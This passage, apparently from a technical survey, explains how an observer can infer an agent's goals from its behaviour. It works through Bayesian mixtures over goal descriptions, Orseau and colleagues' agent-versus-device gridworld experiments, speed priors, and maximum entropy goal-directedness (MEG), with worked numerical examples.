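So far each goal has had one description. A rich language will usually offer several, and their weights add up, because the observer's prior probability that the system has a certain goal is the total weight of all the descriptions of that goal. Suppose that goal G has a single description of 20 bits, while goal H has five descriptions of 22 bits each. Their weights are

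$$2^{-20} \quad\text{and}\quad 5 \times 2^{-22} = 1.25 \times 2^{-20}$$

If G and H fit the record equally well, H is more probable, at 0.556 against 0.444 for G. An observer who looked for the goal with the shortest description would report G, the less probable goal.

Adding up weights requires a rule for when two descriptions give the same goal. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the yellow object" agreed in all 100 mazes, but they are different goals because their scores would differ in some other mazes. It is harder to decide whether doubling every score changes the goal. Oesterheld notes that $u$ and $2u$ represent the same preferences. Under the $\epsilon$ planner they also give the same policy, so an observer can safely merge them. But under the exponential planner, doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so an agent with $2u$ makes fewer mistakes.

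An observer who only wants a forecast doesn't need to group descriptions by goal. Averaging over descriptions gives the same mixture prediction as averaging over goals, because the five descriptions of H lead to identical forecasts and their weights add up. Grouping matters only when the observer has to name the most probable goal. It can then be hard, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs give every outcome the same score.

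### What Levin's coding theorem implies

A theorem from algorithmic information theory limits how far such sums can depart from the shortest description. Imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The probability of producing a particular program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, as *The Coding Theorem* explains, provided that no program is the beginning of another. The probability that a random program prints the string $x$ is then

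$$m(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

This is at least $2^{-K(x)}$, the contribution of the shortest program. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that it can't be much more, a result that Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* sets out alongside the easy direction. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|-\log_2 m(x) - K(x)| < c$$

By the coding theorem, a string with a great many long programs must also have a fairly short one. *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015) uses the theorem to estimate $K(x)$ from $m(x)$.

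For goals written as strings in a general-purpose language, this means that counting every description instead of only the shortest can raise a goal's weight by a factor of at most $2^c$, where $c$ is the same for every goal. But $c$ depends on the language and may not be small. Five extra descriptions are enough to reverse a two-bit lead, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Like the invariance theorem, it determines which of two goals has more weight only when their lengths are far apart.

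The theorem also doesn't cover every case an observer may face. In a small, specialised language, a goal may have many long descriptions and no short one. The sum $m(x)$ counts only programs that print the same string, but two descriptions of a goal may be different strings that score every outcome alike. And an observer who already knows the maze wants the length of a goal given that knowledge. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, proves a version of the theorem for descriptions that take background information as given, using a special definition of the conditional distribution, and notes that no such version holds under the classic definition of conditional probability.

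### The guarantee for the mixture

The main theoretical argument for a mixture is a bound on its log loss. A forecaster's log loss on one event is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so giving a probability of 1/2 costs one bit. Let $w_g$ be the prior weight of goal $g$. The mixture gives the whole record the probability

$$M(B) = \sum_g w_g\,P(B \mid g)$$

No term in this sum is negative, so $M(B) \ge w_h P(B \mid h)$ for any single goal $h$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

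$$-\log_2 M(B) \;\le\; -\log_2 P(B \mid h) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_h}$$

The product of the probabilities that the mixture gives to successive events is $M(B)$, so the left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss. This loss therefore exceeds any candidate's by at most $\log_2(1/w_h)$, which is 20 bits for a weight of $2^{-20}$. Orseau and colleagues state the bound for a mixture of devices, which are systems described without any goal, and the proof for goals is the same.

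The right-hand side is also the two-part total of $h$, so the mixture's total loss is never greater than the smallest two-part total on the list. For the 100 mazes, T has a two-part total of 22.9 bits, and the mixture of the four goals has a total loss of 21.7 bits. If the observer is sure that the goal is one of these four and rescales their weights to add up to 1, the bound becomes much tighter. Compared with an observer who knew the goal from the start, the mixture then loses at most 1.2 extra bits if the goal is T, 2.2 if it is C or Y, and 3.2 if it is F.

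The proof makes no assumption about where the record came from, so the bound holds even if none of the candidates is right. The bound is less useful in that case, since it only ensures that the mixture does almost as well as the best of the bad candidates.

### The guarantee for a single hypothesis

Forecasting at each step with the hypothesis that currently has the smallest two-part total has no such guarantee. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example in which the expected log loss is infinite. A coin is fair, but the observer starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, that it is fair and that it always lands tails. If the first toss is tails, the always-tails hypothesis fits better, so the observer uses it and gives heads a probability of zero, although the next toss is as likely to be heads as tails. The mixture puts 2/3 on always-tails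 and 1/3 on the fair coin, so it gives heads a probability of 1/6.

A planner that allows for mistakes prevents infinite losses because it never gives a possible action a probability of zero. Measuring squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, also prevents them. If the true hypothesis is among the candidates, both methods have finite bounds on squared error, but the bound for the single hypothesis is far weaker. Poland and Hutter put it at $21/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For a 20-bit hypothesis, the bound is about 22 million, compared with 14 for the mixture.

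They also show that the gap is not just a product of the proof. One of their examples translates easily to the maze. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal weight. Under one, the agent always goes to the top-right corner. Under each of the others, it goes there until a certain maze, then goes to the bottom-left corner from that maze on. The switch comes at maze 1 under one hypothesis, maze 2 under another, and so on up to maze 1,023. In fact the agent never switches.

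Poland and Hutter apply a variant of minimum description length prediction to this case. For each possible next event, the observer finds the best hypothesis for the record plus that event, then compares the weights of these hypotheses. Through maze 1,023, some surviving hypothesis always predicts that the agent will switch in the next maze, and its weight equals that of the true one. The forecast is therefore 50-50 for 1,023 mazes in a row, with a loss of one bit each time. The mixture accounts for how many hypotheses support each outcome. Only one of the 1,024 hypotheses predicts that the agent will go to the bottom left in the first maze, so the mixture gives that outcome a probability of about 0.001. The mixture's losses over all 1,023 mazes add up to exactly 10 bits, which equals the upper bound.

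The gap does less harm in other cases. Poland and Hutter also consider a fair coin where the alternative hypotheses have biases ever closer to 1/2. The total squared error can again grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses, but the error on each toss shrinks steadily for a very long time. They regard this behaviour as tolerable in practice.

### When the errors come

The switching example also shows a weakness in the mixture's guarantee. Each visit to the top-right corner rules out one more hypothesis about when the agent will switch, but the rest gain weight. By maze 1,023 only two hypotheses are left, and the mixture gives the bottom-left corner a probability of 1/2. Its worst forecast comes last, after 1,022 correct ones. A simplicity prior would make this failure unlikely, since an arbitrary late switching date takes many bits to write down. But as Poland and Hutter note, the bound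 on squared error doesn't imply any rate of convergence, because the errors need not shrink steadily. The bound does limit how often the mixture can be far off. For a true hypothesis of 20 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most 1,386, but they could come at any time.

This is a serious limitation for a system that is about to enter a new kind of situation. The 100 mazes gave no evidence about which of the four goals was right, so the mixture still has its whole allowance for error when the agent meets its first unfamiliar maze. If the agent's goal is F, the mixture can lose all 3.2 extra bits on that one forecast.

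A total excess of 20 bits is negligible when spread over a million forecasts. But if it all falls on one event that was nearly certain under the true goal, the observer gave that event a probability of about one in a million.

A mixture still limits how badly the observer can be surprised. By the same inequality, applied to a single step, the mixture's loss on the next forecast exceeds that of any goal's own forecast by at most $\log_2$ of one over that goal's current posterior probability. For a goal that still has a probability of 1/9, the excess is at most $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. If the observer has committed to a different goal, only the planner's allowance for mistakes limits the loss.

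### Keeping only the leading goals

The practical objection to mixtures is the computation they require. Statisticians faced this problem when averaging over models of how variables depend on each other. In *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, Madigan and Raftery (1991) count about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ candidate models of one common type for just ten variables. They report that a few models usually have much higher posterior probabilities than the rest, but the many improbable ones still contribute substantially to the average. In a regression problem they cite, it took several hundred of the 4,096 possible models to account for 90% of the posterior probability.

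Ramachandran and Amir use sampling to keep the computation manageable. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and visits the more probable ones more often. At each step it needs the optimal policy for the current reward function, which takes a lot of computation to find from scratch. The algorithm instead starts from the previous policy, since a small change in the rewards usually changes the policy only slightly.

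Madigan and Raftery's solution, published in 1994, is to average over a much smaller set of models, which they call Occam's window. They discard any model whose posterior probability is less than 1/20 of the best model's. They also discard any model that contains a simpler, more probable model as a special case. They chose the cutoff of 20 based on the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and they cite suggestions ranging from 10 to 1,000, the highest for forensic evidence in criminal cases.

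A cutoff of 20 corresponds to 4.3 bits, so all four maze goals are well inside the window. The preference for simpler models would be risky to apply to goals. It is meant for cases where one model is a special case of another, and neither "reach the corner" nor "reach the cheese" is a special case of the other. If an observer extended the preference to discard every goal that is longer and less probable than another, only T would remain.

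Madigan and Raftery defend the window as an accurate account of how scientists treat discredited models, not as an approximation to the full average. They acknowledge that the two can give different answers, because the discarded models may together hold a large share of the probability. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997) later called the window an ad hoc procedure in *Bayesian model averaging for linear regression models*. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) report that averaging improved predictions of data outside the sample in their examples, though that is an easier test than predicting a system in a new kind of situation.

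For goals, the main danger is that the window discards candidates over small differences in length. A goal that fits the record perfectly but takes five more bits to describe than the leading goal falls outside the window, and a different language could easily erase that difference. Once the observer gives that goal a weight of zero, the bound on the mixture's loss no longer covers it. Further evidence can't raise its weight again, even if the system does have that goal, unless the observer puts it back on the list of candidates.

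## Agents and devices: when no goal is the better explanation

A posterior over goals always adds up to 1, even if the system is a clockwork toy. An observer who considers only goals will therefore always find a most probable goal and can never conclude that the system has none. Orseau and colleagues add the hypothesis that the system is a device, which the observer describes directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Their method uses behaviour alone to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device.

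Calling a system an agent or a device doesn't specify how it works inside. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path to be explained. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without searching ahead, so it too just reacts to its input. However, a mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

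### Two mixtures with equal weight

The observer makes a list of devices and a list of goals, gives each entry a prior weight within its own list, and forms two mixtures:

$$M_d(B) = \sum_d w_d\,P(B \mid d) \qquad M_g(B) = \sum_g w_g\,P(B \mid g)$$

Here $B$ is the sequence of the system's outputs, and both mixtures take its inputs as given. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. These halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

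$$P(\text{agent} \mid B) = \frac{M_g(B)}{M_d(B) + M_g(B)}$$

Orseau and colleagues report the log loss of each mixture over the whole record, $-\ln M_d(B)$ and $-\ln M_g(B)$, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The mixture with the lower loss describes the record better, and a difference of $x$ nats corresponds to odds of $e^x$ to 1 in its favour.

For each goal, they average over every possible error rate $\epsilon$, as the previous section described for the case of one best action per step. In general, several actions can be equally good:

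$$P(B \mid g) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{T} \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{T^+}\,\epsilon^{\,T-T^+}\,d\epsilon$$

If the system took one of the best actions at step $k$, then $n_k$ is the number of best actions at that step. Otherwise it is the number of remaining actions. The integral gives the same first factor as in the earlier formula. Ties between best actions increase the code length of even perfect behaviour. For example, if the target lies diagonally across an open floor, two moves are equally good, and each step adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

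The average also determines how reliable the observer expects the agent to be. If the agent has taken a best action in $T^+$ of $T$ steps, the probability that it takes one in the next step is $(T^++1)/(T+2)$. This probability is 1/2 before the first step and 37/38, or about 0.97, after 36 best actions in a row.

### The gridworld

The experiments use a yellow triangle that can move up, down, left or right in a walled grid with four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed places. The experimenter steers the triangle, so each trajectory is a made-up example of a kind of behaviour rather than the output of a trained system. The list of goals has one entry per balloon, all with equal weights. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else.

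The devices react only to a context, which consists of the triangle's last action and the kind of cell now in front of it. With four actions and six kinds of cell (wall, empty, and the four colours), there are 24 contexts and therefore $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. Orseau and colleagues also allow a device to be unreliable. Each context has its own unknown probabilities for the four actions, and the observer averages over all possible values with equal weight. If the system has been in a context $n$ times and took a certain action $n_i$ of those times, the device mixture predicts that action with probability

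$$\frac{n_i + 1}{n + 4}$$

The mixture starts at 1/4 in each new context and gradually learns any habit the system has there.

Circling is the simplest case to check by hand. If the triangle turns at every step, only four contexts come up, and in 25 steps it visits one of them seven times and the others six times each. The probability of seven identical reactions in one context is 1/120, and the probability of six is 1/84, so the negative log probability of the whole record is $\ln 120 + 3\ln 84$, or 18.08 nats. The published table gives 18.01, which is probably a misprint, since the posterior printed below it is consistent with 18.08.

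| Trajectory | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Better description and its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 19.40 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 6.85 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 11.49 |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | device, 17.24 |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 34.18 |
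| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 2.47 |

Most of these results agree with what people would say. The roundabout route takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, but the agent mixture still predicts it better, because the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it are even worse predictors of where it turns. Orseau and colleagues remark that people may be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, and that it seems less like an agent once they have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls isn't one of the four goals, so the 17.24-nat lead is only over balloon-seeking.

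For the random trajectory, guessing each of the 100 moves with probability 1/4 would give a loss of $100\ln 4$, or 138.6 nats, which is lower than the loss of either mixture. The posterior still gives the device a probability of 0.92 because it only compares the two mixtures with each other. Someone who saw only that number might think the observer had identified a mechanism in the system. Comparing each mixture's loss with that of pure guessing would prevent this mistake, and measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) include that comparison.

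### Letting the agent change its mind

In one trajectory the triangle heads for one balloon (the text calls it magenta in one place and blue in another), turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. Under any single goal, much of this path is a mistake. The ordinary agent mixture has a loss of 92.14 nats, which is 27.66 nats more than the device mixture's, so the device mixture would be favoured by odds of about a trillion to one.

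Baker and colleagues had pointed out that people often switch goals partway. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues use a switching prior, which is a mixture over sequences of goals. After step $t$, the agent keeps its current goal with probability $t/(t+1)$ and draws a new one with probability $1/(t+1)$. With this prior, the loss on the same path drops to 30.30 nats, and the agent mixture wins by 34.18 nats, or about 700 trillion to one. The first verdict was extremely confident but wrong by the experimenters' own account of the path, because it considered only agents that never change their goal.

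The prior comes from data compression. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*, point out that an ordinary mixture is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single model, which may not be good enough if the source changes. Averaging over sequences of models fixes this, but four goals and 100 steps give $4^{100}$ sequences. Their algorithm gets the exact average while storing just one weight per model. If the best sequence switches $m$ times in $n$ steps among $N$ models, the extra loss is at most

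$$(m+1)(\log_2 N + \log_2 n) \text{ bits}$$

For one switch among four goals in 100 steps, that is 17.3 bits, or 12 nats, whenever the switch happens.

Allowing for goal switches only slightly lowers the log-probability of the behaviour of an agent that never switches. The probabilities of keeping the goal multiply to $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdots \tfrac{t}{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{t+1}$, so the penalty after $t$ steps is at most $\ln(t+1)$, which is 4.6 nats after 100 steps. A switch at step 20 carries a penalty of about $\ln 21 + \ln 4$, or 4.4 nats. Predicting a move perfectly instead of guessing gains 1.39 nats, so the new goal has to explain at least four moves to make up for the switch. This keeps an observer from explaining a random walk as a series of short-lived goals.

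The switching prior didn't work well with the integral over $\epsilon$, so for this trajectory Orseau and colleagues averaged over 50 evenly spaced error rates instead. They warn that this approximation may get worse after a few hundred steps.

### The corridor

In the goal-switching trajectory, the triangle doesn't seem to be heading for the magenta balloon between steps 3 and 19, and this becomes clearer from step 10, when it enters a corridor. But the posterior over goals doesn't settle on any of the other three balloons, because they all lie in roughly the same direction and the same moves lead towards all of them. The posterior is uncertain again after the triangle turns away from its first target, and green becomes clearly the most probable goal only once the triangle has passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

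Inside the corridor, an observer can predict the next step with confidence but not the destination. Suppose the three goals are equally probable, a different turn at the far end leads to each balloon, and the triangle has made 16 best moves in a row. The mixture gives each turn a probability of about one third. An observer who has guessed one goal gives its turn a probability of 17/18 and each other direction 1/54. If the guess is wrong, this observer's log loss is 4.0 nats, compared with about 1.1 for the mixture.

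The switching prior also keeps the observer from ruling out any goal. After step 50, each of the four goals still has a weight of at least $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac{1}{51}$, or about 0.5%, no matter how badly it has predicted. An observer using Madigan and Raftery's window would have permanently dropped a goal that predicted badly enough.

### What averaging over goals changes

An observer could use the single best goal instead of the agent mixture. With four equally weighted goals, the mixture's loss is at most $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, higher than the best goal's. On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the best goal's loss is therefore between 9.92 and 11.31 nats, which is 6.85 to 8.24 nats lower than the devices' loss.

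That observer would have an unfair advantage from choosing the goal after seeing the path without counting the information needed to specify it. If the observer also counts the $\ln 4$ nats needed to specify one of the four goals, the lead is between 5.46 and 6.85 nats. Even at the lower figure, the odds are 236 to 1 that the system is an agent. Averaging over goals barely changes this conclusion, although in the corridor it greatly changes the forecast of where the triangle is going.

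The choice matters more for the random trajectory, where the device mixture leads by only 2.47 nats. Replacing the agent mixture with the best single goal, without a penalty for selecting it, could cut that lead to 1.08 nats and the probability of a device from 0.92 to 0.75. The difference can be larger with a longer list of goals. Picking the best of a million after the fact can raise the agent's score by up to 13.8 nats, which would be enough to reverse the result for the straight path if the device had led by the same 6.85 nats.

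### When the right goal is not on the list

Suppose the triangle starts on open floor, facing left, with all four balloons above it and to its right. It moves ten cells left and then ten cells down to an empty cell, because its goal is to reach that cell.

All 20 of its moves are mistakes under every balloon goal, so the agent mixture has a loss of 16.9 nats. The device mixture has a loss of 13.7 nats, because it only has to learn "keep going the same way" and account for one turn that this rule doesn't predict. The posterior probability that the system is a device is then 0.96. If the observer adds the empty cell as a fifth goal and weights all five equally, the agent mixture's loss falls to 11.6 nats, and the probability that the system is an agent rises to 0.89.

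So a verdict of "device" may only mean that nobody thought of the right goal. Missing that goal also changes the forecasts. Suppose the triangle starts its next run in the same row as the empty cell, to the left of it and again facing left. The device mixture gives a probability of 0.73 that the triangle moves left again, while the fifth goal gives a probability of 0.95 that it turns round and goes right.

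The balloon goals do better here than random guessing, which would have a loss of 27.7 nats, because the average includes error rates near 1. An observer could therefore assign a high probability to "agent" for a system that moves away from everything on the list, but that would not be evidence that the system wants a balloon.

Adding more goals makes it more likely that the right one is on the list, but it shrinks each goal's share of the prior. With a million equally weighted goals instead of four, the prior penalty for the right goal is 13.8 nats instead of 1.39. The extra 12.4 nats would more than cancel the agent's lead of 6.85 nats on the straight path, unless many of the new goals also predicted that path well. The devices already have a similar penalty, because their mixture spreads its weight over all possible reactions in 24 contexts. Part of the agent's advantage in the successful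 cases therefore comes from the experimenters' choice of four goals they knew were relevant.

### The thermostat

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain a description in terms of beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as an agent. The device follows the rule "if the temperature is below the set level, start heating", while the agent has the goal "keep the temperature close to the set level".

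They didn't run their method on a thermostat, but the result for these two descriptions is easy to work out. Both predict the same switching, so if the observer allows the same error rate for each, both give any record the same probability. The posterior odds then depend only on the lengths of the two descriptions. If those are equal, the probability of an agent stays at 0.5 however long the observation lasts, and a small change in the description language could tip the odds either way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. The method doesn't reproduce that intuition in this example, though 0.5 is a fair description of a system that both stances predict equally well.

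Connecting the thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater might separate the two. The rule implies that the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room, while an agent that wants a warm room should stop. *Discovering Agents* proposes testing whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow through a pipe, for example, would not change size if the pipe were wider.

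The test works only if the observer knows what the agent believes. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett gives the full intentional description: the thermostat perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to raise it. An agent that still thought so after the rewiring would behave exactly like the device. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, accept this consequence. They ask whether the system's internal states can stand for beliefs, true or false, that follow Bayes' rule, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. The observer must therefore know the system's internal workings, which they admit is a strong assumption.

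Bennett also holds that talk of goals is worthwhile when it unites behaviour that a physiological account would leave unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and a physiological account would probably not reveal anything that these episodes have in common and the rest of its behaviour lacks. Saying "It is looking for food" unites them. In terms of description length, one goal replaces a long list of rules. A thermostat has only one rule, so giving it a goal would not shorten the description.

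### Agents hidden among the devices

The gridworld devices are deliberately simple. In principle, Orseau and colleagues would prefer to include every computable device, each weighted by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program. This weighting is a version of the Solomonoff prior. A mixture of all these devices would eventually learn to predict any computable behaviour, but it would also contain every agent.

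To see why, take a program that contains the rules of the environment and a planner, and that works out which action serves whatever goal comes with it. Let its length be $c$ bits. Adding the description of a goal $g$ turns it into a device that acts exactly like an agent with that goal, and this device needs at most $L(g) + c$ bits. The device mixture includes such a program for every goal, so if the goals have weights of $2^{-L(g)}$,

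$$M_d(B) \;\ge\; \sum_g 2^{-L(g)-c}\,P(B \mid g) \;=\; 2^{-c}\,M_g(B)$$

The agent mixture can therefore never lead by more than $c$ bits, however long the record or purposeful the behaviour. This limit is low if the planner is short in the chosen language. If the list of goals is equally unrestricted, the device mixture's lead is also limited, because the goal of copying a device takes only a few more bits than the device itself. Two universal mixtures would thus always stay within a fixed number of bits of each other, and that number would depend on the language. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative and say that the probability depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame.

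Orseau and colleagues suggest charging devices for computation time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study priors that do so. In the version they introduce, a program of length $\ell$ that runs for $t$ steps has a weight of

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

Every doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. A device that imitates an agent has to do the agent's planning, so if that takes a billion steps, the penalty grows by about 30 bits. A planner for a small grid might need only 10,000 steps, which adds 13 bits. The penalty therefore separates agents from devices most in hard tasks such as Go. For now, it is only of theoretical interest. Filan and colleagues show that their prior takes doubly exponential time to compute, and Orseau and colleagues used neither that prior nor the Solomonoff prior in their experiments.

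Penalising devices for the time they take creates the opposite problem. Agent descriptions are not penalised for time spent planning, so an observer can avoid the penalty on any slow device by describing it as an agent whose goal is to copy that device. Everything may then look like an agent. As a possible correction, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each goal a weight of $2^{-2L(g)}$, which counts its length twice.

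Whether this is enough depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Suppose the copying goal is $k$ bits longer than the device. Under the version above, the device counts as $\ell + \log_2 t$ bits and the copying goal as $2(\ell + k)$, so the observer prefers the copying goal only if the device runs for more than $2^{\ell+2k}$ steps. But in Schmidhuber's original speed prior, as Filan and colleagues show, a program's own length already counts twice. The device then counts as about $2\ell + \log_2 t$ bits, and the observer prefers the copying goal once the running time exceeds roughly $2^{2k}$ steps, however long the device's program is. The correction also penalizes real goals. A 20-bit goal is penalized by another 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, twice the lead that the agent description had on the straight path to the balloon.

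## Maximum-entropy measures of goal-directedness

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by supposing that the system pursues a certain goal than by treating every action as equally likely. Orseau and colleagues' posterior lacks this comparison. The observer still needs a planner to turn the goal into predictions. MEG derives its planner from the maximum entropy principle, a general rule about what to assume when the evidence leaves several possibilities open.

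### The most random policy that fits

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse moves towards the cheese or away from it. Suppose an observer knows only that the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse may succeed equally often on both sides, or 95% of the time on the left and 65% on the right, or the reverse.

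In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume the most random probability distribution consistent with what the observer knows. Entropy measures this randomness as the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of each outcome. It is zero if one action is certain and $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, if two actions are equally likely. Of all the policies that get the cheese 80% of the time, the most random one gets it 80% of the time on each side.

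Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the principle to agents that act step by step in a changing environment. They measure the randomness of a policy $\pi$ by its causal entropy:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\Big]$$

"Causal" means that each action can depend on the states the agent has already reached, but not on later ones.

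Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the entropy of the whole course of events would be a mistake, because it would also count the environment's randomness and make the modelled agent too fond of risk. Suppose a safe route is worth 6, while a shortcut is worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The shortcut is worth 5 on average, so with $\beta = 1$ maximum causal entropy gives it a probability of 0.27. An older, simpler formula weights each course of events by its chance of happening times $e^{\text{reward}}$. This raises the shortcut's probability to 0.96, because the lucky outcome gets most of the weight.

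Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss. For the mouse, forecasting 80% success on each side gives an average loss of 0.50 nats, however the successes divide between left and right. Forecasting 95% on one side and 65% on the other gives a loss of 0.42 nats if that is right, but 0.77 if the two sides are swapped.

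This caution applies only to actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to large populations of interacting agents. Among the policies that match the same features of the behaviour, it treats the most random as the least biased explanation of the data. The principle doesn't spread probability over the different goals that might explain the behaviour.

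### MEG for a known goal

For a given goal $g$, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average score that a policy could achieve, from the worst to the best, and find the most random policy for each. Together these policies, $\Pi_g$, model agents at every level of competence. MEG compares the one that best predicts the system with a uniform guess among $A$ actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_g(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_g}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{A}\Big)\Big]$$

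Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy. If the observer has only a record of the system's behaviour, they replace the expectation with an average over that record.

Say the mouse's goal scores 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With a single decision, the most random policies choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, so the odds of moving towards the cheese are $e^{2\beta}$ to 1. Odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, require $\beta = \ln 2$. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

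$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

compared with $\ln\tfrac12 = -0.69$ for guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that a choice between two actions allows.

A system that acts at random scores zero for every goal, and any system scores zero for a goal that its actions can't affect. The score doesn't depend on the units of the goal, because the observer fits $\beta$ to the behaviour. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, the log loss for a perfect mouse would be 0.13 nats under the original goal and 0.018 nats if all the goal's values were doubled. Fitting $\beta$ cancels the doubling, so $u$ and $2u$ count as the same goal.

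### Soft value iteration and fitting beta

When the system makes several decisions, the observer works backwards from the last. The value of each final action is simply its expected utility. At every earlier step $t$, the observer calculates

$$V_{t+1}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s,a)} \qquad Q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U_t + V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

where $U_t$ is the utility received at step $t$ and $s'$ is the state that follows. The predicted policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t(s,a)}$. This procedure is called soft value iteration because $V$ is a softened maximum. For large $\beta$ it is close to the value of the best action, and for small $\beta$ the other actions also matter.

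Ramachandran and Amir's planner uses the same exponential rule, but computes $Q$ as if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The two planners can make different predictions even about a very reliable agent. Suppose two doors lead to equally good pieces of cheese. All four moves behind the first door lead to the cheese, but only one move behind the second does. Ramachandran and Amir's planner gives the doors equal probability, whereas soft value iteration makes the first door four times as likely because it has four successful continuations.

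The observer must still find the $\beta$ that predicts the system best. The slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to $\beta$ is the system's actual average utility minus the average utility of the predicted policy, so the observer raises $\beta$ if the system does better than predicted and lowers it if the system does worse. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.6. The predicted average is 0 at $\beta = 0$, which is too low, and 0.76 at $\beta = 1$, which is too high. It equals 0.6 at $\beta = \ln 2$. Predictive accuracy has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. For a perfect mouse, $\beta$ would grow without limit, but the score would still converge to 0.69.

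### When the goal is unknown

If the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of candidate goals. In their experiments, a small neural network represents the utility function, and the search adjusts the network and $\beta$ together. The result is the score of the best-fitting goal, which includes no penalty for the goal's length and doesn't show whether other goals fit almost as well. In the 100 mazes from the first section, all four goals get the same score.

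Without a length penalty, the observer needs another way to exclude the copying goal, which rewards the system for doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues restrict what a goal may refer to. For example, a utility function over the states of a grid can't directly reward an action. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

One reason to infer a single best-fitting reward function, instead of a distribution over reward functions, is that it takes less computation. When Gleave and Toyer wrote, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had worked only in fairly simple environments, whereas maximum causal entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots. They show that with linear reward functions, maximum causal entropy methods are equivalent to finding the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable, so these methods also return a single reward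 function.

### MEG as evidence in bits

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. This makes it easy to connect with Bayes' rule. If MEG is the average gain per decision, then over $n$ decisions the goal's two-part total is

$$S(g) = L(g) + n\log_2 A - \frac{n\,\mathrm{MEG}_g}{\ln 2}$$

ignoring the cost of fitting $\beta$. The middle term is the number of bits needed to encode the actions by pure guessing. A goal is worth naming if the last term, the bits it saves, exceeds its description length.

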